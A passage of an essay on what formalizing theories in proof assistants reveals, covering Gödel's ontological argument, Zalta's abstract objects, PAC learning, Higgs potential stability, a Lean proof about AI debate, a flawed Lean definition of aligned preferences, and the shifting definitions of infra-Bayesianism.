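where □ means "necessarily". In words, φ necessarily implies every property that x has. A thing then exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something that has it.

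Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated the argument for automated provers, which are programs that search for proofs on their own. One of these, Leo-II, detected that Gödel's axioms contradict one another, as Benzmüller recounts with Daniel Kirchner and Edward Zalta in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019). The contradiction arises like this:

1. Take a property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself. It implies every property, because there is never a counterexample. By Gödel's definition, this empty property is an essence of everything.
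2. For anything to exist necessarily, something would have to have the empty property. That is impossible, so nothing exists necessarily, and necessary existence is an empty property too.
3. As an empty property, necessary existence implies its own negation. It is positive by axiom, so its negation is also positive, which the first axiom forbids.

The full derivation also covers worlds from which no world is possible. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, confirms that the derivation needs no assumptions about how possible worlds are related.

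While transcribing Gödel's manuscript, the logician Dana Scott had added a clause to the definition requiring that φ also be a property of x, which changed the concept itself. Nothing has the empty property, so it is no longer an essence of anything, and the contradiction disappears.

The contradiction in Gödel's axioms is a very good example for people who favour formalizing early, but with some qualifications. Scott had fixed the definition without a computer, long before anyone showed that it needed fixing. The contradiction also doesn't show which assumption to blame. Benzmüller and Scott later removed it in two different ways, by changing the definition of essence or by changing "necessarily implies" so that empty properties no longer imply everything. Finding the contradiction also took a program that searches for proofs. Lean would have accepted Gödel's argument if someone had merely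 typed it in, since everything follows from contradictory axioms. Benzmüller points out that Lean's core has no counterpart to the automated provers and model finders used in the original experiments, so the Lean version mostly proves again what people already knew.

### Consistent, but is it right?

Scott's axioms are consistent, but they imply that everything true is necessarily true, a result known as modal collapse. Suppose it is raining. A God-like being then has the property of being such that it is raining. In Scott's version, being God-like is an essence of any God-like being, so being God-like necessarily implies having this property. The axioms also imply that a God-like being necessarily exists, so it is necessarily raining.

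Lean accepts both the proof that God exists and this proof of modal collapse, the conclusion that nothing could have been otherwise. Many philosophers take the collapse as a reason to change the axioms, but someone who already believes the conclusion may welcome it. *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller 2022), which came out of experiments with a proof assistant, gives a version that avoids the collapse and does not use essence or necessary existence. Formalizing the argument evidently did not lock in the troublesome definition.

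The Lean version did bring out a hidden assumption. Gödel had an axiom that combining positive properties gives a positive property, with a footnote extending it to any number of them. By listing the axioms behind each proof, Benzmüller found that this axiom and the first one above are enough to prove that a God-like being is possible, which is a large part of the whole argument. The proof relies on combining no properties and on combining just one:

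- Combining no properties gives a property that everything has. This is therefore positive, and its negation, the empty property, is not.
- "Combining" a single positive property shows that it stays positive under any equivalent description.
- Combining all the positive properties gives the property of being God-like, which is therefore positive. If no God-like being were possible, this would be the empty property under another description, and the empty property is not positive.

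Benzmüller thinks this is arguably more than Gödel's footnote intended, and a companion article restricts the axiom to at least two different properties. The proof was valid, but someone had to read it to decide that it was too easy.

### A paradox that came back

Zalta is still developing his theory of abstract objects. In it, a thing can have a property in two ways. A real detective exemplifies the property of being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes, an abstract object, only encodes it. For any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet the condition.

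Philosophers have known since the 1970s that this kind of theory can lead to a paradox. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let *a* be the abstract object that encodes only K. If *a* exemplifies K, then *a* encodes a property that it does not exemplify. That property can only be K, so *a* does not exemplify K. But if *a* does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property that it does not exemplify, so it exemplifies K. Zalta's theory avoided the paradox by banning mention of encoding from the formulas that define properties, so K was not a property.

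When Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta represented the theory in Isabelle, they discovered a way around the ban. The theory also contains definite descriptions, phrases of the form "the y such that…", and the ban did not cover formulas inside them. It therefore allowed the following condition on x: the y that is identical to x and encodes some property it does not exemplify has a property that everything has. If x encodes such a property, the description refers to x and the condition is true. Otherwise the description refers to nothing and the condition is false. The paradox returns because the condition picks out exactly the things K was supposed to pick out.

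Zalta revised the theory, and in later versions an expression of this kind may fail to name any property. The fault was in the basic definition of which expressions name properties, and it appeared only when two parts of the theory were used together. Of the cases here, this one best fits what people who favour formalizing early would predict. The theory was unsettled, formalizing it exposed a fault that Zalta had missed, and he changed the theory instead of working around the fault.

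### Textbook proofs about learning

Learning theory is more settled than metaphysics, but its textbooks leave out details that a proof assistant requires. A decision stump is a very simple classifier that labels a number 1 if it is at most some threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a learner guesses the true threshold by taking the largest example labelled 1. A classic theorem states that, for any probability distribution of examples, the learner's error will be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough examples.

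The usual proof takes an interval that ends at t and has probability exactly ε. If any example falls in it, the learner's guess does too, so the error is at most ε. The chance that all n examples miss it is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is small if n is large.

However, *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) explains that there may be no interval ending at t with probability exactly ε. Suppose each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, t is 0.5 and ε is 0.25. An interval that ends at 0.5 has probability 0.5 if it contains 0, and probability 0 if it doesn't. Starting the interval at the largest θ for which [θ, t] has probability at least ε repairs the proof. The interval without its left endpoint then has probability at most ε, which is enough to bound the error. Proving this was the hardest part of the formalization.

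The theorem is true, but two of the three standard textbooks that Tassarotti and colleagues consulted prove it with the faulty argument. The third defines the interval correctly, and an erratum to that book had already pointed out the error in one of the other two, so readers had noticed the error without Lean.

The formalization changed one definition. On paper, the learner returns a classifier, which is a function. To discuss the probability of getting a good classifier, we have to say which sets of functions have probabilities, and there is no standard way to do this for functions in general. In Lean, the learner therefore returns the threshold instead. For decision stumps this makes no practical difference, since the threshold determines the classifier.

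Tassarotti and colleagues also seem to have introduced an error when translating their result back into English. Their printed theorem requires n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) − 1 examples. If ε and δ are both 1/2, this allows n = 0, but nobody can learn a threshold from no examples. The formula is correct for n + 1 examples, and a vector labelled n in their Lean code does have n + 1 entries. The formal theorem is presumably correct, but Lean does not check the English version printed in the paper.

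More recent libraries have exposed other hidden assumptions. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a Lean library of 354 theorems built by AI-driven proof search with human guidance, corrects a 2024 paper by Krapp and Wirth on measurability, the question of which sets have probabilities. *VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes another library, AI4SLT, which covers results such as Dudley's entropy integral. Building it revealed implicit assumptions and missing steps in the standard presentations. These findings affect hypotheses and proofs but leave the basic idea of learnability, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, much as it was.

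### A false theorem about two Higgs fields

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, and a popular extension has two. The potential energy of these fields must be stable, meaning that it has a lower bound. A widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis and three co-authors gave a condition for stability. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add this condition to Physlib, a physics library. Tooby-Smith chose the 2006 paper because it looked easy to formalize and unlikely to contain mistakes, but its main theorem turned out to be false.

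We can write the potential as

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k),

where K > 0 is the overall size of the fields and k is a point in a ball of radius 1 that describes how the two fields compare. The 2006 paper claimed that V is stable exactly when, at every k, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This does ensure that V has a lower bound for each k separately. Stability requires a single lower bound that works for every k.

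In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². These satisfy the condition, because J₄ is zero only at k = (1, 0, 0), where J₂ is also zero. Now let k = (cos t, −sin t, 0) for a small positive t. As K varies, the lowest value of V is

−J₂²/(4J₄) = −(1 + cos t) / (4(1 − cos t)).

This is about −100 when t = 0.1 and about −10,000 when t = 0.01. It keeps falling as t approaches zero, so V has no lower bound.

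The mistake was to assume that because each k has a bound, a single bound works for every k. Lean does not allow this step without a proof, and here no proof exists. The definition of stability was fine, and it made it possible to prove the theorem false. Tooby-Smith doesn't expect much effect on later work, because only borderline potentials are affected and many physicists consider only the K² term when they discuss stability.

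### What changed in the debate theorem

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a human to answer alone. Two systems argue opposite sides, and a human judges. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that one version of this works even if the debaters and the judge have limited computing power. The debaters' arguments can use an oracle, a source of random answers that might represent human judgements. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a DeepMind project, proves in Lean that the main protocol gives correct results with high probability.

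The project had to specify what a random computation is, and it chose probability distributions with finitely many outcomes. It also had to decide which resources to count. The Lean version counts only oracle queries and leaves out memory use, so it formalizes less than the paper proves.

The Lean version also changed the definition of K-Lipschitz, the protocol's limit on how sensitive a computation can be to the oracle. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most some amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times that amount. The paper requires this for any two oracles, whereas the Lean version compares only the oracle in use with others.

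The two definitions can require very different values of K. Suppose a computation queries the oracle 100 times with the same question and returns yes only if every answer is yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability p, the computation returns yes with probability p¹⁰⁰. Near p = 1, a small change in p changes p¹⁰⁰ by about 100 times as much, so the paper's definition requires K = 100. The Lean definition requires only K = 2 if the oracle in use answers yes half the time.

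More computations therefore meet the new condition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The formalization weakened a hypothesis that was stricter than necessary, but it did not find a mistake in the paper. It also did not test the more debatable modelling choices, such as the assumption that human judges behave like an oracle with fixed probabilities. The theorem is true whether or not people behave this way, so a formal proof of it can't test that assumption.

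### A definition of alignment that indifference satisfies

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944 concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If someone's preferences obey a few axioms, that person ranks lotteries by expected utility for some utility function. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a Lean proof of the theorem and then defines an AI with aligned preferences. Such an AI must obey the axioms, have a utility function, and meet two more conditions, which with shorter names are:

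```lean
deference : ∀ p q, (∀ r, human p r → human q r) → ai p q
safety    : ∀ p x, catastrophic x → 0 < p x → ∃ q, ai q p
```

Here `ai p q` means that the AI considers lottery p at least as good as q, and `human p q` means that humans do.

The deference condition is backwards. Li explains in English that if humans prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r, the AI should prefer p to q, but the code swaps p and q in the "if" part. Suppose humans rank lotteries consistently and like q at least as much as p. Then `human p r` implies `human q r` for every r, so the AI must like p at least as much as q. An AI that reverses the human ranking satisfies the condition, and one that shares it fails unless the humans are indifferent between all lotteries.

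The safety condition is meant to make the AI avoid catastrophes. It requires that for any lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery that the AI considers at least as good. But every lottery is at least as good as itself, so any AI meets this condition.

The axioms have a more basic problem. Under the usual continuity axiom, if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse. Li's version requires p to be better than r but allows q to be as good as either, so we can take q = p. Then anyone who prefers a holiday in Paris to one in a remote village must prefer some gamble between the two to a certain trip to Paris. But Li proves from another axiom that Paris is better than every such gamble, so nobody who prefers anything to anything else satisfies the axioms.

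Under this definition, an aligned AI is indifferent between all outcomes, including catastrophes. Total indifference satisfies the axioms, so they are consistent and Lean can accept all of this. The theorem that a utility function exists is true but trivial, since the function can give every outcome the same number. A placeholder in the code that is supposed to construct utilities returns 0 for every outcome, which happens to be correct for every set of preferences the axioms allow.

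A standard test would have exposed the problem: proving the theorem's easy converse, that anyone who maximizes expected utility obeys the axioms. Li writes that preferences based on utility satisfy all the axioms, but the code printed for this claim proves only independence. An attempt to prove continuity would have failed for any utility function that gives two outcomes different values. None of the paper's listings contains a theorem about the alignment structure, so they don't test that definition.

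Another listing assumes a result about learning rewards from human comparisons, although the text presents it as proved. The assumption is that if a reward model fits a nonempty dataset with no direct contradictions, its preferences are complete and transitive. This is false as written, because the code lets a model have any preference relation, including one that consists of a single comparison and is therefore not complete. You can prove anything from a false axiom, but Lean's command for listing axioms would at least show which theorems depend on this one.

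### When a proof fails and when it doesn't

These cases suggest that failed proofs are better at exposing assumptions that are too weak than assumptions that are too strong. Degenne noticed that a condition on random variables was too weak when a lemma about sums could not be proved. The claim about Higgs potentials failed because its condition was too weak to ensure stability. Assumptions that are too strong, such as Li's continuity axiom, only make proofs easier. Gödel's contradictory axioms are the extreme case. To catch this kind of fault, someone has to build a nontrivial example that satisfies the assumptions or have a program search for a contradiction.

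When a proof fails, people still have to decide what to change. VALG, an AI system that Zhang and colleagues built for research in learning theory, sorts failures by whether the problem is in a single step, the plan of the proof or the statement of the theorem. In nine runs on open problems, two produced candidate theorems that matched the original question. The other seven ended with special cases, restricted methods or extra conditions. A proof assistant can verify a narrower theorem of this kind, but people have to judge whether the new question is still worth asking.

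A consistent definition of the wrong thing produces no error, so a person has to read the definitions. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, measured how much reading that takes. Their tool removes everything that matters only to a theorem's proof and keeps whatever could affect the theorem's meaning. For a theorem about Brownian motion, it kept 14 of 227 items. For each of eight theorems from a project on prime numbers, it removed at least 99% of the items. In a cryptography project that consists largely of definitions, it removed only 27% on average.

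A new theory of agency would probably look more like the cryptography project, with many new definitions and few long proofs, so people would have to read most of it themselves. The figures also already rest on the assumption that everything in mathlib is correct. In the Higgs paper, the definition of stability captured the physics and the theorem was false, so Yanahama and Sannai seem to draw the wrong lesson when they cite it as a sign that formal statements can fail to capture what people mean.

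It is hard to estimate from such cases how often formalizing a theory exposes its faults. Researchers are more likely to publish a formalization that found a paradox than one that found nothing, and a project abandoned halfway may leave no paper. Missed faults are even harder to count, because the resulting paper reports a success, as Li's does. Tooby-Smith's result is better evidence than most, because it comes from one of the first physics papers anyone tried to formalize, and nobody had picked that paper for its errors. But it is only one paper, and if its theorem had been true, the formalization would probably have just added a few lemmas to Physlib.

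## How infra-Bayesian belief states have been redefined

Zalta revised the theory of abstract objects because people had put it into a proof assistant. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, has changed at least as often without being put into one. They recorded many of their second thoughts in edit notes, replies to comments and later posts, so we can see how a young theory's definitions change when no code depends on them.

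### Beliefs that leave most of the world out

A Bayesian agent gives each of its hypotheses a probability and shifts weight towards those that predict well. The usual guarantees about such agents assume that one of the hypotheses is true. In episode 14 of the AXRP podcast (2022), Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a way to analyse reinforcement learning when we can't assume this. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, explains why the assumption fails for an agent in the real world. The world contains the agent, and possibly other agents that are more complex, so no hypothesis that the agent could easily compute describes the world perfectly.

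Infra-Bayesianism addresses this by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, "every second bit is 0" leaves the other bits open. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the agent's belief is the set of all of them. This is a **credal set**, meaning that it is closed (it contains its limits) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). The agent judges a plan by its expected value under the worst distribution in the set, as if an adversary, called Murphy, picked the distribution after seeing the plan. If the real world fits the description, the plan's expected value is at least that high.

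### A belief about two outcomes

Suppose there are two outcomes, and all the agent knows is that outcome 1 has a probability p between 0.4 and 0.7. A plan is worth x if outcome 1 happens and 0.5 if outcome 2 happens, so its expected value is px + 0.5(1 − p). This is linear in p, so the lowest value is at one end of the range:

- If x = 0.8, the worst case is p = 0.4, and the plan is worth 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.
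- If x = 0.2, the worst case is p = 0.7, and the plan is worth 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29.

Now the agent learns that outcome 1 has happened. A Bayesian would discard outcome 2 and rescale. An infra-Bayesian also discards outcome 2 but records what that branch contributed as an extra number, b. Each p becomes a pair (m, b), where m = p is the probability left on outcome 1 and b = 0.5(1 − p). The two extreme pairs are (0.4, 0.30) and (0.7, 0.15). A pair's value is mx + b, and Murphy picks the pair with the lower value, which gives 0.62 for x = 0.8 and 0.29 for x = 0.2, as before.

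Without b, only the numbers 0.4 and 0.7 would remain, and Murphy would always pick 0.4, even for x = 0.2, where the worst case was p = 0.7. No other set of numbers would work either, because the lowest value of mx is always the smallest m times x. That is a straight line in x, while the correct value bends at x = 0.5, where Murphy switches from one end of the range to the other.

The agent can then rescale so that a payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1. Here it subtracts 0.15 from each b and divides everything by 0.55, which gives the pairs (8/11, 3/11) and (14/11, 0). The second pair has a total probability above 1, so the set is no longer a credal set. A comment on *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, one of the original posts, points out that updating a credal set generally produces something that isn't one.

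When only one outcome is left, the agent prefers a higher x with or without b. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example where b changes the decision. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It assigns no probabilities to the two possible environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS. In COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that landed and 0 for naming the other side. In REVERSE HEADS, the agent earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

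Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent would have said "tails" if it had landed tails. In each sum below, the first number comes from the heads branch and the second is b.

| Call on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

If we ignore b, both calls have a worst case of 0 and the agent is indifferent. If we include b, it says "tails", as it would have decided before the toss. If it would have said "heads" after the coin landed tails, b for COPY is 0, the worst case becomes 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", and it should say "heads". An agent that updates this way never regrets a plan just because it has learned something the plan allowed for.

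Kosoy later acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions. Two groups reached the same rule from different starting points, which is some evidence for it. The rule remains in every later revision of the theory.

### The general definitions

An **a-measure** is a pair (m, b) in which m assigns a non-negative mass to each set of outcomes and b ≥ 0. An **sa-measure** also allows negative mass, provided b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0, where m⁻(1) is the total of the negative part of m, counted as a negative number. For example, mass 0.1 on outcome 1, mass −0.2 on outcome 2, and b = 0.3 give an sa-measure, because 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 ≥ 0.

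Let f give each outcome a payoff between 0 and 1, and write m(f) for the sum of the payoffs weighted by m. The expectation of f under a set B of such pairs is

E_B(f) = inf (m(f) + b), taken over all (m, b) in B.

Two different sets can have the same expectations. Suppose B contains the ordinary distribution (0.4, 0.6) with b = 0. Adding the sa-measure from the last example gives masses (0.5, 0.4) with b = 0.3. The new pair is worth at least 0.1 more than the original for any payoffs between 0 and 1, so Murphy would never pick it, and including it in B doesn't change the expectations. The **upper completion** of B contains every sum of a member of B and an sa-measure. It is the largest set with the same expectations as B, up to closure and convexity.

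An **infradistribution** is a nonempty, closed, convex and upper-complete set of sa-measures that meets three more conditions. First, its minimal members have no negative mass, where a member is minimal if it is not the sum of another member and a nonzero sa-measure. Second, the expectation of f is uniformly continuous in f. Third, constant payoffs of 0 and 1 have expectations 0 and 1 respectively.

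Appel and Kosoy proved that the set is unnecessary, because each infradistribution corresponds to exactly one function h that maps payoffs f to a value and is monotone, concave, uniformly continuous and normalized in the same way. Before the update in the two-outcome example, h(f) is the smaller of 0.4f₁ + 0.6f₂ and 0.7f₁ + 0.3f₂. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case where h is linear. Later theorems can rely on the properties of h without using sa-measures, which makes h a natural interface.

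### Changes during and after the first write-up

The theory began as a correction. Appel set out to write a short post tidying up Kosoy's earlier notes on "incomplete models". By their account, the idea didn't really work once they got into the mathematical details, and Kosoy then found a more general version that did. People who favour starting early would expect this, although here it took only careful writing on paper.

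They also stopped treating a hypothesis as a set of environments, because adding an environment to the set sometimes made no detectable difference. Suppose one environment always returns 0 and another always returns 1. Adding a third that returns whatever the agent's action was changes nothing detectable, because whichever action the agent takes, the first two already allowed the result. They replaced the set with a *belief function*, which takes a policy (a plan for every situation) and returns the set of possible results. This is more general because every set of environments gives a belief function, but some belief functions don't come from any such set.

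A third change was to the definition of closeness between measures. The original post on infradistributions used the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which compares the averages that two measures give to functions with a slope of at most 1. According to an edit note, which gives no further explanation, weak convergence turned out to be the right concept. Under weak convergence, the average of every continuous function has to converge. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, put mass n at the point 1/n² and mass −n at 0. Under the metric, this measure is at most n × 1/n² = 1/n from the zero measure, so the distance approaches 0 as n grows. But the average of √x is n × 1/n = 1 for every n. An expectation could therefore jump even though the measure barely moved under the metric. The two notions agree for probability distributions, so the difference matters only because the theory allows negative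 mass.

The authors had more trouble deciding what to add in an upper completion. If one adds only a-measures, the pair (0.5, 0.4) with b = 0.3 is no longer redundant. This corresponds to removing the cap on payoffs: if outcome 2 is worth 10 and outcome 1 is worth 0, the pair is worth 4.3 and the original distribution is worth 6, so Murphy would pick the pair. Without a cap, it is also unclear how to rescale a belief, since there is no reason to fix the value of 1 instead of the value of 10. Appel recalled in a reply to a reader that the two had switched opinions about three times, because new results kept making the other option look better.

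Another reader pointed out that Appel and Kosoy count m⁻ as negative, while most mathematicians define the negative part of a measure as a positive quantity and subtract it. Appel agreed that this should probably change, but said it might be a pain because the pages with the proofs were so slow to edit. The slow web editor thus caused lock-in on a very small scale.

### What Nirvana is worth

Some environments depend on an agent's policy as well as its actions, as in puzzles where a predictor guesses the agent's choice in advance. To represent them, Appel and Kosoy use the Nirvana trick. For each policy, the belief includes an environment in which the predictor expects that policy. If the agent does something the predictor did not expect, it goes to Nirvana, a state of very high reward. To keep the agent out of Nirvana, Murphy picks the environment in which the prediction is correct.

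That works only if Nirvana is worth enough. Suppose a correct prediction gives the agent 0.4, while a wrong one gives it nothing 99% of the time and lets it defy the prediction and reach Nirvana the other 1%. If Nirvana is worth 1, the wrong prediction gives the agent only 0.01 on average, so Murphy prefers it and the trick fails. If Nirvana is worth infinity, Murphy always avoids wrong predictions that the agent has any chance of defying, which lets the theory represent more decision problems.

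*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gave Nirvana a value of infinity, though it noted that a value of 1 would be more elegant. Negative mass on Nirvana would then be worth minus infinity, so the post had to forbid it. The post worked with a-measures but completed its sets using sa-measures, and it added another kind of object, the surmeasure, to track events with an arbitrarily small but nonzero chance of Nirvana. According to the post, this led to kludges throughout.

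By April 2021 the authors understood where Nirvana came from. If a belief is contradictory, Murphy has no distributions to choose from, so the payoff is the infimum of an empty set, which is the largest value available. This is 1 if payoffs run from 0 to 1, and infinity if they can be any real number. The 2020 post had combined payoffs between 0 and 1 with an infinite Nirvana, so it had to treat Nirvana as a special event outside the rest of the theory. In a later review of the introduction, Appel wrote that Nirvana had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows from the mathematics.

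Appel later called the 2020 post on belief functions "somewhat embarrassing" and blamed its clutter on writing it as soon as possible instead of waiting for everything to become elegant. Another cause was that its proofs used sets of sa-measures throughout. Proofs that took pages with sets often took a few lines with h, but the authors had not yet worked out how to express all of their concepts in terms of h. This experience bears out Ringer's warning about choosing interfaces early and is direct testimony in favour of waiting, though the wait need not be long, since the replacement came about eight months later. In the meantime, Appel had told a reader that the formalism would probably become much more elegant while the basic results held up.

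The 2021 work also revised how to update when an agent conditions on its own action and does not care what would have happened otherwise. The original view was that giving the excluded branch a value of 0 was the closest analogue of ordinary conditioning. In the two-outcome example, this gives the pairs (0.4, 0) and (0.7, 0), so Murphy always uses the distribution that gave the observed outcome the lowest probability. If the excluded branch is worth 1, the pairs are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.3), and for any payoff below 1 Murphy uses the distribution that gave the observed outcome the highest probability. The 2021 work concluded that 1 was the right choice. The definition of updating did not have to change because it already let the user choose the value of the excluded branch.

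### Narrower beliefs under the same symbol

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* extended the theory to agents that regard themselves as part of the physical world, and changed the belief state to a *homogeneous ultracontribution*. A *contribution* is like a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1. A homogeneous ultracontribution is a nonempty, closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. The agent now tries to minimize its worst-case expected loss instead of maximizing its worst-case expected reward.

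Switching from reward to loss only changes the sign. If losses run from 0 to 1, one can define reward as 1 minus loss. A contribution with a total of 0.7 then behaves like an a-measure with b = 0.3, since the missing 0.3 carries no loss. But this requires b and the total to add up to 1. Of the rescaled pairs in the two-outcome example, (8/11, 3/11) meets this condition and (14/11, 0) doesn't. No ultracontribution has the same expectations as the updated belief in that example, because on a single outcome an ultracontribution's value is always a straight line in x.

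Homogeneous ultracontributions are therefore more general than credal sets but less general than infradistributions. Kosoy has said it isn't clear how general the definition of a belief should be. Physicalism seems to work better with homogeneous ultracontributions than with credal sets, but the first results on learning algorithms suggest something even narrower than credal sets.

These differences are easy to miss because the posts reuse the same notation. In 2020, □X stood for the infradistributions on X. In work on infra-Bayesian logic it stands for the homogeneous ultracontributions, and in recent introductory material for the credal sets. The definition of "infrakernel", a function that returns a belief, at first included certain continuity conditions and later did not. Each post defines its own terms, so the reuse isn't an error, but someone who combines theorems from two posts has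 to check that □X means the same thing in both.

### A logic that works on finite sets

Kosoy also proposed a logic in which statements are beliefs of this kind. "A and B" is the intersection of two sets of contributions, and "A or B" is the smallest convex set that contains both. Kosoy wanted to write hypotheses as formulas and give shorter formulas more weight, much as AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, favours shorter programs. Kosoy warned that the definitions might have flaws, and later edit notes confirmed one. The logic requires "and" to be continuous, but it is not continuous on infinite sets.

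For example, let Aₙ be the belief that the outcome is exactly 1/n, and let B be the belief that it is exactly 0. "Aₙ and B" is a contradiction for every n. As n grows, Aₙ approaches B, but "B and B" is just B, so the conjunction jumps from a contradiction to a sensible belief in the limit.

A group guided by Kosoy later tried to repair the logic by looking for a category (a collection of spaces and permitted maps) in which all the operations behave as required. None of the several candidates they tested worked, and they couldn't tell whether the obstacle was mostly technical or a sign of a deeper problem. A restricted version of the logic, limited to finite sets and without statements about other statements, does work and covers all their examples.

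Nobody has found a definition for the full logic, so there was nothing to lock in. The fault in the first version is the kind a proof assistant would catch. To define a model of the logic in Lean, Kosoy would have had to prove that "and" is continuous, and would have got stuck. But work on paper also exposed the fault, and Lean would not have shown which category to use instead.

### A computation that might not be running

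*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) introduced the clearest conceptual change. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent cares about which computations the universe runs, and a function called the bridge transform determines these from a joint belief about mathematics and physics.

Suppose there is one computation, whose answer is either 1 or 2, and one possible state of the physical world. The bridge transform outputs pairs, where the first entry is the true answer and the second is the set of answers that the physical world is compatible with. The pair (1, {1}) means that the answer is 1 and that something in the world depends on it, so the computation is running. The pair (1, {1, 2}) means that the answer is 1 but nothing in the world depends on it, so the computation isn't running.

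Under the original "liberal" transform, any belief that allows (1, {1, 2}) also allows (1, {1}). The agent can therefore never rule out that every computation is running, a restriction known as the monotonicity principle. Among other things, a selfish agent with several copies of itself could care only about the copy that was best off. The new "conservative" transform keeps the possibilities in which as little as possible is running, and then adds whatever else the definition of a hypothesis requires. The two transforms give:

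| What the agent believes beforehand | Liberal transform allows | Conservative transform allows |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is 1 | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |
| Nothing at all | (1, {1}), (2, {2}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |

Under the old definition, which uses the liberal transform, a more specific belief always leads to a more specific result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the example of an agent that knows nothing to show that this isn't true of the new definition, which uses the conservative transform. The liberal transform leaves every possibility open for this agent, while the conservative one makes it certain that the computation isn't running. If the agent then learns that the answer is 1, the conservative transform adds the possibility (1, {1}), which the agent had previously excluded.

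Any theorem that relied on this property needs a new proof and may be false. The post states that it makes a significant part of the original work obsolete. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* had built on that work while calling the framework "still somewhat tentative". Because no software identifies which results are affected, readers have to check the quantum mechanics work theorem by theorem.

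The monotonicity principle lasted at least three years, even though the original post discussed its consequences at length. Little prevented its replacement except the lack of a published alternative, although from outside the delay looks like lock-in.

It is also unclear whether the conservative transform is the right one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that the intersection of any collection of hypotheses is again a hypothesis, and offers results like this as weak evidence that the concept is natural. The evidence does seem weak, because many definitions that consist of closure conditions have this property. The post suggests a much better test for future work, which is to list the properties that a bridge transform ought to have and prove that only one function has them all. That might confirm the conservative transform or lead to yet another definition.

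### Starting again from credal sets

In an edit note to the introduction, Diffractor and Vanessa now advise newcomers to start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of the original sequence, partly because the sequence's notation is obsolete. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* develops the theory of learning with only credal sets, to keep the mathematics simple. Contributions, and sets of them, which Gelb calls supracontributions, appear only in the fifth part, where the agent faces predictors. A reader can therefore learn most of the theory without encountering b in any form, although b was introduced for updating.

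Gelb's sequence only partly replaces the old one. According to the edit note, the original posts contain some results not covered anywhere else, so anyone who needs them still has to learn the obsolete notation. For some other results, the proofs accompanying the new sequence cite the matching proposition in the old one and then prove it again for credal sets, sometimes by a different argument.

Infra-Bayesianism therefore only partly supports the prediction that researchers drop bad definitions quickly and with little effort when a theory exists only on paper. Its developers did drop them quickly, but readers have to translate between versions, and some results have not been translated.

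### Which changes an interface would have absorbed

If all later work had used only the function h and its properties, not the sets behind it, some of these revisions would hardly have affected that work. Others would have changed h itself or the theorems about it.

| Revision | Kind | Effect on work that used only h |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of environments, then belief functions | Generalization | Small, except for theorems that need an actual set of environments |
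| Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, then weak convergence | Equivalent for probability distributions, but not for signed measures | None, though the proof that sets correspond to h has to change |
| Which pairs to add in an upper completion | Change of concept, since the versions disagree about which beliefs are the same | Large, because h has to accept different payoffs |
| Nirvana worth infinity, then 1 | Change of concept | Large, because the theory represents fewer decision problems |
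| Conditioning on one's own action: excluded branch worth 0, then 1 | Change of concept | None where theorems allow any value for the excluded branch |
| Reward, then loss | Equivalent redefinition | Signs and inequalities reverse |
| Infradistributions, then homogeneous ultracontributions | Restriction, the reverse of a generalization | Most theorems survive, but some updates produce beliefs outside the new class |
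| Liberal bridge transform, then conservative | Change of concept | Large, because a basic property becomes false |
| Infradistributions, then credal sets, in the new introduction | Restriction, for teaching | The same as for ultracontributions, and more updates fall outside the class |

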